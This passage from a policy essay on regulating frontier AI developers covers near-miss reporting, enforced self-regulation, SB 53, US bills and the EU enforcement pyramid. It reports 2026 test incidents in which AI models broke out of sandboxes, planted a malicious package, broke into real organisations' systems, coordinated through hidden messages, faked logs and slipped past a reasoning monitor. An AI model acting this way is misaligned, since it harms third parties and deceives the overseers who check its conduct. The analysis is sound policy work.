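These arguments are compatible, since developers may be the only people able to write a good plan even though outsiders cannot tell whether it is good. The supporters' conclusion goes too far because they assume that developers who know how to prevent a catastrophe will also want to pay to prevent it, when most of the losses would fall on other people.

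Careful and careless developers have the same record only if catastrophes are the only events worth recording, so the sceptics' claim that the records are the same is the weak point in their argument.

### What three quiet years can show

Suppose six developers have each worked for three years without a catastrophe, which makes 18 developer-years. If each developer has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. To find the highest risk that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

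(1 − *p*)¹⁸ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.15

The record therefore rules out only annual risks above about 15% per developer. Showing that the annual risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 developer-years without an incident, or 500 years for six developers.

A clean record is even less useful for comparing developers. A developer with a 5% annual risk of catastrophe has an 86% chance of getting through three years without one, compared with 99.7% for a developer with a 0.1% annual risk. A customer or regulator who sees two clean records learns very little about which developer is fifty times more dangerous.

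The calculation also assumes that the developer-years are independent and that the risk is constant, and neither is true of AI. Developers use similar methods, so one flaw may affect them all. If all six developers would fail together, they provide three years of evidence instead of 18, and the limit rises from 15% to 63%. The risk also changes as models improve. A clean record from 2023 is weak evidence about the risk from Astra, which can break out of a hardened browser. Counting only the most recent year leaves six developer-years and a limit of 39%.

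Anyone who believes the risk is low needs evidence other than the lack of catastrophes, although none of this means that the risk is anywhere near 15%.

### Counting near misses

The obvious alternative is to observe precursors, which are events or weaknesses that could lead to a catastrophe and are much more common than catastrophes themselves. They include near misses, bad test results and faults that an audit finds in a safeguard.

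Aviation has the best-known system. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which now receives roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days.

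Nuclear regulators also estimate how close a near miss came to disaster. The rate of catastrophes is the rate of precursors multiplied by the chance that a precursor turns into a catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that chance by working out which remaining defences would also have had to fail. It counts an event as a precursor if the chance of damage to the reactor core was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The regulator put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand. No equivalent calculation exists for AI, because nobody has mapped how a model's failure would turn into a catastrophe in comparable detail.

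Recording near misses doesn't help unless someone acts on the records. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that, 85 times since October 2021, a helicopter and an airliner there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

Tests can produce evidence much faster. Six developers would take 500 years to accumulate 3,000 developer-years, but an automated tester could attack a safeguard 3,000 times in a day. If every attack fails, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such attacks would succeed, although this result doesn't cover other kinds of attack that real attackers may try.

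### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI developers had a series of near misses of their own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models were supposed to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

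In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Models escaped a sealed test through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face |
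| 30 July | Anthropic | Three Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, the earliest in April |
| By 24 August | Meta | A similar break-out during testing |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5, deliberately given internet access for a test, took unauthorised actions online |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth Claude case, dating from January |

These precursors were easy to miss. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. The search missed the January case, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts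 and found no others of similar severity.

The incidents were also hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and disregarded evidence that the targets were real. A regulator that received only the July report might have concluded that fixing the network connection was enough.

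Anthropic had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release tests. Once the company knew what to look for, it built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A few dozen runs are enough to detect a difference that large, so a developer can learn something from a precursor within days. It is less clear how the newer models would behave outside a test, since they took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

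Anthropic also checked its safeguards against the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This useful finding did not require a catastrophe, but outsiders know about it only because Anthropic ran the check and published the failure.

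Independent investigators can reduce that dependence if the developer lets them see enough. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregularities well before then. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic's agreement gives METR wider access, including to employees, who may share confidential information.

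### Why SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI case

Around 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a message board where agents left one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Yet on 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

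Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on harm that has already happened.

| What SB 53 counts as an incident | The OpenAI case |
|---|---|
| Access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported death or injury |
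| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception clause comes closest to applying. Faking logs looks like deception of the developer. The clause exempts behaviour in a test designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so the exemption probably did not apply. It is harder to say whether the attack showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge that. The official also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August.

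Lawmakers deliberately narrowed the definition through amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. By contrast, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported at the time that New York's 2025 bill also covered potential harm from hacking. Reports required only after an injury can't warn of the first catastrophe. There is still a reasonable case for a narrow definition, since an office flooded with trivial reports might overlook the serious ones.

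It also undermines one of the best arguments for SB 53, which is that the law will produce evidence for later policy. That evidence is supposed to ease what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed. The break-ins were some of the most informative evidence of the year, but the law did not require the companies to report them. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, California's own expert report had suggested an AI incident registry in 2025, like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

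On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models getting round a developer's internal controls.

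Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, later added in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had advocated a California duty to notify victims. A developer would have to tell another organisation promptly in writing if a model under development or evaluation broke through that organisation's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or information.

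These changes would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and probably most of Anthropic's cases. But notifying a victim doesn't inform the state, and the notice duty would not cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks the proposal could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors may struggle to afford the safeguards. That is a reason to look carefully at who would have to comply, but it does not make the gap in the law smaller.

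In November, Governor Newsom's administration recommended going further, with a plan that includes broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

### When each argument wins

The case for developer-written rules is strongest when the precursors to a catastrophe are common, people other than the developer can see them, and experts understand how they lead to it. Nuclear power nearly meets these conditions. Hacking by AI models meets some of them, since the break-ins were frequent enough to study and each had a victim who could check the developer's account. A duty to report such incidents to the state would make it much safer to let developers choose their safeguards against hacking.

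The sceptics have a stronger case when a catastrophe could arrive with little warning or the developer controls all the evidence. Someone who uses a model to help make a biological weapon may leave no near misses to count. A model that escapes its developer's control may also falsify the records that would reveal the escape, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale. Regulators would have to rely mostly on tests and audits for these dangers, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither loss of control nor biological capability has an agreed method of evaluation. The institute also warns that definitions can take years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

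Much also depends on what happens to a developer that reports. OpenAI's disclosure led to an investigation by California's Attorney General, whereas a company that never searched its logs would have drawn no attention. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but does not offer the kind of waiver that pilots receive. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If that summary is nearly empty, readers won't know whether developers had few incidents, failed to look for them, or found only kinds that the law doesn't require them to report.

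## Enforced self-regulation: rules written by firms and approved by a regulator

A regulator can read a developer's rules before they take effect and send them back if they are too weak, even if it can't measure safety by counting catastrophes. No current law on safety frameworks gives anyone this power. Braithwaite (1982) built a model of corporate control around this power in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, drawing on interviews with over 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies.

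### The model, step by step

Braithwaite thought that governments would never be able to afford enough inspectors, and that companies left to themselves would ignore safety advice that cost them money. His model works as follows:

1. The government orders each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
2. Citizens' groups and other interested parties comment on the draft.
3. The agency approves the rules or returns them for revision. It may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set by the legislature.
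4. The company sets up an independent compliance group, which inspects the business. Firms too small to afford one stay under direct government inspection.
5. Government inspectors audit the group's independence and toughness, partly by checking how many offenders the company has disciplined.
6. If management overrules the group, its director must tell the agency. A director who fails to do so commits a crime.
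7. The state can prosecute the company for breaking its own rules.

The sixth step responds to a problem in drug testing. In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring laboratories to have internal quality units. Companies argued that these units would stop writing frankly if officials could read their reports, and the FDA agreed not to ask for them routinely. Braithwaite's compromise keeps the reports private only as long as management follows the group's advice.

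OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a compliance group is the Safety Advisory Group, but it consists of company leaders, and the framework gives regulators no right to be told when top management rejects the group's advice. Braithwaite's model would require a more independent group and make it a crime for the group's director to hide such a rejection from the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, later described the model as a middle path between self-regulation and direct government command.

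### Why the company should write the rules

Braithwaite's main argument is that rules written for one company can be both simple and precise. Many countries have a general rule that accounts must be "true and fair", but a company on trial can usually find an expert to defend its methods. A detailed code would be easier to enforce, but one code would hardly suit both a corner shop and a multinational bank. If each company writes its own accounting rules and an agency ratifies them, any departure from them is an offence by definition.

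Likewise, if an AI developer promised only to test its models "as appropriate", an agency with the power to send the rules back could insist on a named test and a date.

Company rules can also change faster. When researchers discover a new carcinogen, a general rule may take years because every affected industry objects to something different. Under Braithwaite's model, the agency orders all companies to write stricter rules at once. Willing companies can start following their new rules while the agency argues with the rest. A company that invents a better safety test can also replace its old one, and the agency need not worry that every other company will demand the same exemption.

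Braithwaite also expected companies to take their own rules more seriously. One drug company executive told him that if the company fudged research results, it was the health department's job to find out. Managers can't as easily dismiss a rule as foolish if they wrote it, though he concedes they will feel less committed to a text the agency forced them to change. Companies would also pay for most of the inspections, so the price of their products would better reflect the cost of making them safely.

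He gives two examples of private inspectors doing more than government ones. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry body that policed American stockbrokers, inspected 45% of its members. In 1969 the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside NASD. At one Australian drug factory, three inspectors from the parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week each time, which adds up to at least thirty days of inspectors' time a year. A single government inspector came for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

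These comparisons measure how much inspectors examined, but give little evidence of what they did when they found a problem. NASD was also an industry association, so its record is better evidence for inspection by peers than for a company inspecting itself. Braithwaite accepts that companies may be more capable of regulating themselves without being more willing to do it, so he wants their compliance directors to answer to the state.

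### The case for unequal standards

Company-specific rules may be stricter for one firm than for another. Braithwaite defends this with an argument by the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser. A firm obeys a standard only if obeying costs less than the expected penalty for ignoring it. A stricter standard makes the firms that obey it cleaner, but leads others to stop obeying.

Suppose ten factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant. If the law requires a 50% cut and all ten obey, they emit 500 tonnes together. If the law requires an 80% cut, the six modern factories obey and emit 120 tonnes between them, but the four old ones find it cheaper to risk the penalty and still emit 400, so the total rises to 520. If an agency instead required 80% from the modern factories and 50% from the old ones, and all ten obeyed, the total would fall to 320.

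The argument for unequal standards is much weaker for the worst dangers from AI. An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so one developer's care doesn't make up for a rival's carelessness in the way that one factory's low emissions make up for another's high ones. Penalties are also easier to raise when there are only a dozen firms to watch. Unequal standards make more sense where costs differ between developers and the public's exposure isn't affected, such as in how a company organises its testing staff.

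### Mines, cars and oil

In 1982 no industry used enforced self-regulation in full, but several used parts of it. Under American mining law, an operator could ask the regulator for permission to replace a general safety standard with its own method if the replacement guaranteed "no less than the same measure of protection". The regulator granted about 600 of these petitions in roughly five years, and each took about three person-days to investigate and approve. Operators also wrote their own ventilation and roof-support plans, which the regulator had to approve.

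The state did punish breaches. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sent a company official to prison for sixty days for not following the approved roof plan. The agency seldom cited companies for breaching rules they had petitioned for, which officials attributed to the companies' commitment to those rules. Companies may also have asked for rules that were easy to follow. One mining official blamed the country's last four major disasters on weak plans. Braithwaite takes this as a reason to focus on plans, but it may also mean that the agency had been approving weak ones.

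Two environmental cases resemble the situation of AI developers. In one, an appeal court upheld penalties against Chrysler for departing from the specifications it had given the government, even though its cars still met the federal emission limits. Under that principle, a developer that skipped a promised test could not defend itself by showing that the model was harmless. In the other, companies that stored oil had to write spill-prevention plans and could be fined $5,000 a day for departing from them, but the government read a plan only after a spill. California's SB 53 closely resembles the oil rule because it punishes breaches of a document that no official has approved.

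The best-known later example is Britain's safety regime for offshore installations. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, regulations in 1992 required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case, a document in which the operator identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident and argues that it has controlled them. The installation may not operate until the regulator accepts the case, and failing to follow the procedures in it is an offence. At a minimum, the law requires the operator to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means it must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

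Serious oil and gas leaks in British waters fell considerably over the next two decades. It is hard to tell how much the regime contributed, because it covered all installations, leaving no comparison group, and equipment and other safety rules were changing too. Inspections of nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, although the regulator had accepted a safety case for each one. Requiring an accepted safety case seems to have made operators analyse their hazards, but it couldn't replace inspections.

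### The objections, with a dozen developers

Braithwaite's article discusses his model's weaknesses at length. Four bear most directly on frontier AI: the cost of approving so many rules, industry capture of the agency, evasive drafting, and the loss of universal standards.

Approving rules takes less work when there are few companies. Suppose each of twelve developers revises its framework four times a year and each review takes sixty person-days, twenty times as long as reviewing a mining petition. The work would occupy about thirteen full-time officials, and finding people able to judge the frameworks would be harder than paying them.

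Delay is a more serious problem. Braithwaite cites figures showing that nuclear construction permits in 1973 took an average of six months when only the applicant took part and 29 months when an outside party had full standing. OpenAI released Astra less than five weeks after its first warning about the model. An agency could partly solve this by letting developers tighten their rules immediately and requiring approval only for changes that loosen them.

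A deadline for the agency creates a different problem. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed federal scheme that would let developers release a model if government evaluators did not finish in time. It concluded that such a check is only as strong as the agency's capacity. The same would be true of frameworks if they were approved automatically when the agency missed its deadline.

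Regulatory capture would probably increase, because officials would negotiate repeatedly with the same few companies, rely on them for explanations and perhaps hope to work for them. Braithwaite's safeguards are public comment, audits of the compliance group and the duty to report when management overrules that group. Public comment works less well when outsiders can't see the unreleased models that the rules cover.

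Evasive drafting is harder to stop without a settled safety standard, because an official who doesn't know what adequate testing looks like may miss a loophole. Braithwaite replies that precise rules for one company leave its lawyers less to exploit than complex rules for all companies. This is convincing if the agency insists on precision. Even an agency with modest expertise can notice that a framework names no test, sets no deadline or lets the chief executive waive any requirement. Approval may therefore do more to make frameworks enforceable than to make them strict.

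Many of today's campaigners worry about losing universal standards. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards for advanced AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Braithwaite's model addresses this concern by requiring private rules to satisfy a public minimum. But in coal mining, the legislature already had safety standards to build on. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so a legislature that adopted his model without writing a minimum would leave the agency with few grounds for rejecting firms' proposed rules.

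### A clause about competitors

Such an agency would find it hard to decide whether to approve OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors. The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards as long as it stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Whether this is true depends on how far the two models' weaknesses overlap. Suppose a competitor's model would help a determined attacker 10% of the time and the developer's own model 2% of the time, and the attacker tries both. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one model helps is

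1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 11.8%

If the developer relaxes its safeguards until its model helps 9% of the time, the model is still more protective than the competitor's, but the combined chance rises to 18.1%. If instead the developer's model would help only when the competitor's would too, the combined chance stays at 10%.

The clause is more dangerous when several developers have it. If four developers each let their failure rate rise from 2% to 9% in response to the same competitor, and failures are independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding against at least one of the five companies rises from 17% to 38%. All four developers could truthfully say that they were still stricter than the competitor.

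A regulator that received this clause could reasonably require tests on both models to show how far their weaknesses overlap, and ask an outside body to confirm that the competitor's model is comparable. It could also require the developer to seek approval before each relaxation, restore the safeguards if the competitor improves, and never let them fall below a fixed floor. The regulator's power to insist on these changes depends on the legal minimum.

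| Legal minimum | Could the agency reject the clause? |
|---|---|
| The framework must describe the developer's approach, as in SB 53 | No, if the description is clear |
| Safeguards must match those of the industry's best firms | Yes at first, but the standard falls if the best firms relax too |
| A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | Only if the agency can show that relaxing the safeguards would tip the balance |
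| Protection must be no less than a public standard gives, as in American mines | Yes, if the clause lets safeguards fall below that standard |
| Some dangers are intolerable in all circumstances | Yes, for those dangers, because a competitor's release is only another circumstance |

Braithwaite suggests versions of the second and last of these minimums, along with a target such as halving deaths by a certain year. A target for deaths would be useless for catastrophes that have not happened. The last minimum suits the competitor clause best, since it lets the agency forbid firms from relaxing their rules on, say, help with biological weapons, and negotiate over lesser dangers.

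The agency might also do better to act against the competitor. It could if the competitor were another American company under the same law, but probably not if the competitor had published its weights abroad. The clause is easiest to defend in the second case, provided the overlap is real.

### Whether any current proposal allows rejection

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the bill closest to Braithwaite's model. Six members of Congress from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would write, publish and follow their own frameworks and justify any material change publicly within 30 days (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The sections on frameworks include no step in which an official approves a draft or sends it back.

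The bill relies on private verifiers instead. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer's framework is adequate. This goes further than the Illinois audit of compliance. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is enough.

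The bill's penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, cover refusing the verifier access or failing to report, but don't expressly cover failing to take corrective action. The Under Secretary's rules would have to address when corrective action becomes mandatory, so they could close this gap. The bill does let the government refuse one privately written plan, the verifier's plan for assessing developers.

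The minimum requirements could also be used against competitor clauses. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that frameworks must conform to these requirements, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. If the Under Secretary's rules banned competitor clauses, a court could presumably order a developer to remove one, but only after the framework had taken effect.

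Without such a ban, the bill's definitions would be open to dispute. The definition of catastrophic risk covers assistance with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", so a developer might argue that a competitor's release had already made the assistance public. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. That suggests Congress would not want developers to use one model's release to justify releasing another.

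By December, Trahan had revised the bill without its original Republican co-leader, and two rival bills had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would let the government block dangerous models, and that the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. An earlier bill, described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), would also have kept AI systems off the market until they met federal safety criteria.

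The SAFE AI Act would come closest to supplying the missing minimum. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced on 19 November that the act would make safety frameworks mandatory, with civil penalties for violations. According to Hashim and colleagues, the later discussion draft would require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let the federal testing centre require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Those limits would be rules written by firms but with legal force, as in Braithwaite's model. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

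The approval powers in these accounts apply to models, and none of the accounts mentions a power to reject a framework itself. An agency that can refuse a model can press a developer to improve its framework, but only after the developer has paid for training and has customers waiting. The agency also cannot block models that the developer uses only internally, unless the law covers those too. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a statutory body that would set and enforce standards for frameworks, with fines and licensing before deployment as possible sanctions.

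A supervised industry body could also supply the missing approval step. NASD became part of FINRA in 2007, and FINRA still works under the SEC. When FINRA wants to change a rule, the SEC publishes the proposal for comment and then approves or disapproves it. This applies Braithwaite's approval step to an industry's rulebook instead of a single company's. A similar AI body could review each member's framework while a government agency reviewed the body's own rules. Courts have also given rules under SEC supervision some protection from antitrust law, which could matter if AI developers wanted to agree on when to delay a model.

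The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning is modeled on FINRA but without federal oversight, so no agency like the SEC could reject the rules it wrote for its members.

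## Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

An agency that approves a developer's rules must still decide what to do when the developer breaks them. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that neither prosecuting every breach nor trusting every firm to correct its own mistakes works. They propose responsive regulation, in which the agency starts with persuasion, turns to punishment if the firm takes advantage of this, and relents once the firm cooperates again.

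### The game between a firm and its regulator

Part of the argument comes from a game-theoretic model by the political scientist John Scholz. A factory that emits sulphur can either cut its pollution in good faith or evade the rules. The agency can be flexible and overlook technical breaches, or strict and enforce every rule to the letter. The table shows what the factory pays each year and how much sulphur stays out of the air.

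| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | Pays $2 million; 100 tons removed | Pays $4 million; 125 tons removed |
| Factory evades | Pays $1 million; 50 tons removed | Pays $3 million; 75 tons removed |

If the two meet only once, evading saves the factory $1 million whatever the agency does, and strictness removes 25 more tons whatever the factory does. So the factory evades, the agency is strict, and the factory pays $3 million to remove 75 tons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have preferred to remove 100 tons for $2 million. Flexibility is more efficient in this model because it lets the factory use a cheaper and cleaner process, whereas a strict agency might insist on the scrubber that the rules require.

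If the two meet every year, the agency can play tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, and after that it is strict in any year that follows an evasion and flexible in any year that follows compliance. Suppose the factory evades once and then goes back to complying. It saves $1 million in the first year but pays an extra $2 million in the second, when it complies under a strict agency. If the factory gives next year's money a weight of *δ* compared with this year's, evading doesn't pay as long as

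2*δ* ≥ 1, so *δ* ≥ 0.5

The threshold is the same for a factory that evades forever, because it saves $1 million once and then loses $1 million every year after that.

An agency that always trusts the factory gets only 50 tons a year removed, because the factory can evade the rules without consequences. An agency that is always strict gets 75 tons removed, because the factory gets no reward for complying. An agency that plays tit-for-tat gets 100 tons removed, provided the factory cares enough about the future.

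Frontier AI meets some of the conditions for tit-for-tat. A regulator would deal repeatedly with about a dozen developers. Regulators in other fields often meet firms too rarely for tit-for-tat to work, a problem that Braithwaite and a co-author called the "iteration deficit" in the title of a 2015 article. But an AI developer that expects its next model to decide the race may give very little weight to later rounds, and a catastrophe could end the interaction.

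In the model, firms care only about money. Braithwaite found otherwise in his fieldwork in nursing homes, mines and drug companies. Managers often did costly things because the law required them or because they thought them right, even when the risk of punishment was close to zero. Two otherwise substandard nursing homes kept residents who could no longer pay, at a substantial loss. Inspectors who treat such managers as cheats insult them and make them less willing to cooperate.

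Tit-for-tat suits both kinds of firm because it gives conscientious managers the benefit of the doubt and greedy ones a reason to behave. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat of punishment for the 5% was credible. This was one official's impression, but it shows why punishing a few firms may affect whether others obey.

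### Why persuasion needs an apex

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange an agency's sanctions in a pyramid. A workplace safety agency might start with persuasion, then move up to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent revocation. Each layer is narrower than the one below because the agency should need it less often.

The sanctions at the apex make persuasion work because a manager who ignores a polite request knows that further refusals lead to harsher penalties. A more severe apex should therefore mean that more cases are resolved by persuasion at the base. Regulators can also use the apex against firms that fines don't deter, including the few whose owners would rather go out of business than obey.

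But an agency whose only sanction is severe is in a weak position. If a regulator can only take a television station off the air, it can't credibly threaten to do so over a minor breach. The pyramid's middle layers give the agency a proportionate response to each offence. They also let it raise penalties while a firm stalls in negotiations. Otherwise, even a firm that intends to comply eventually can gain from the delay.

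The agency should keep its severe sanctions in the background. A taxpayer who has made an honest mistake will probably apologise and pay if the auditor assumes good faith, but may fight if the auditor opens with threats. Ayres and Braithwaite support this with psychological experiments in which people were less likely to adopt a value as their own when they saw a reward or punishment as the reason for their behaviour.

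They also describe a second pyramid, for a whole industry, which rises from self-regulation through enforced self-regulation to detailed government rules, first with discretionary punishment and then with automatic punishment. The state offers an industry self-regulation first and moves it to a stricter level if it abuses that freedom. American policy on frontier AI has roughly followed this course, from voluntary frameworks to state laws that make them binding, and now to federal bills that would let the government block a model.

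### How well the theory has stood up

The evidence in the 1992 book is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulators had identified a group Braithwaite and his colleagues called "benign big guns". These agencies could take over banks, stop production on oil rigs or keep a new drug off the market, yet they almost never used such powers or prosecuted anyone. The theory predicts this pattern, but one would also expect it from agencies that were too timid or too close to their industries. The study could not measure which agencies achieved their goals.

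Research on British water pollution inspectors suggests that the sanctions at the top of the pyramid can matter less than what firms believe about them. The fines were trivially small, so inspectors bluffed about how bad a prosecution would be and played up the humiliation of appearing in court. Such a bluff stops working once a firm with good lawyers challenges it.

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker published a more direct test in 2009, using a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the country's competition and consumer regulator. They found little sign that the regulator played tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. The survey also measured a gentler kind of responsiveness, based on respectful treatment and repairing harm, which was associated with better attitudes but not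 with better behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite had hoped that one strategy would achieve both. The survey relied on firms' own reports, so it does not refute their theory, but it offers only modest support.

In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black object more broadly that a firm's willingness to cooperate is only one of the things a regulator must respond to. A firm may break a rule because competition forces it to, or because its staff think about risk in a way that hides the problem. An agency may lack the money, legal powers or political support to escalate, and once it has escalated, bad feeling may make it hard to return to milder measures. Several regulators may send the same firm conflicting signals, and no agency can respond to a breach it hasn't detected.

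Most of these objections apply to frontier AI. Anthropic, for example, didn't know about its models' break-ins until it searched its records, so threatening the company beforehand would have helped only if it had led to an earlier search. Ayres and Braithwaite allow for firms that break rules through incompetence, and suggest that an agency persuade them to accept expert advice. But their theory is much more useful for choosing a response to a known breach than for finding one.

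### The European pyramid, rung by rung

The EU has the most complete pyramid for frontier developers. Its levels come from the AI Act's *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. The European Commission, acting largely through its AI Office, has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

| Rung, from the base up | What the Commission can do | When |
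|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Discuss the problem with the developer | At its discretion, before any of the next three rungs |
| Information (Article 91) | Require documents and answers by a deadline | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
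| Safeguards (Article 93) | Request safeguards, or make the developer's own promises binding | After an evaluation raises serious concern, or when the developer offers commitments in dialogue |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent breach |
| Apex (Article 93) | Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate |

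"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the procedural rules of July 2026, lets the Commission investigate such a risk by requesting access to model weights and to everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

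Article 101 of the EU AI Act applies the same 3% ceiling on fines to a developer that withholds information, misleads the Commission or refuses access to its model as to one that breaks the substantive rules. If the ceiling for refusing access were lower, a developer with something to hide would do better to refuse an inspection than to fail one. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the Act contains no such reduction.

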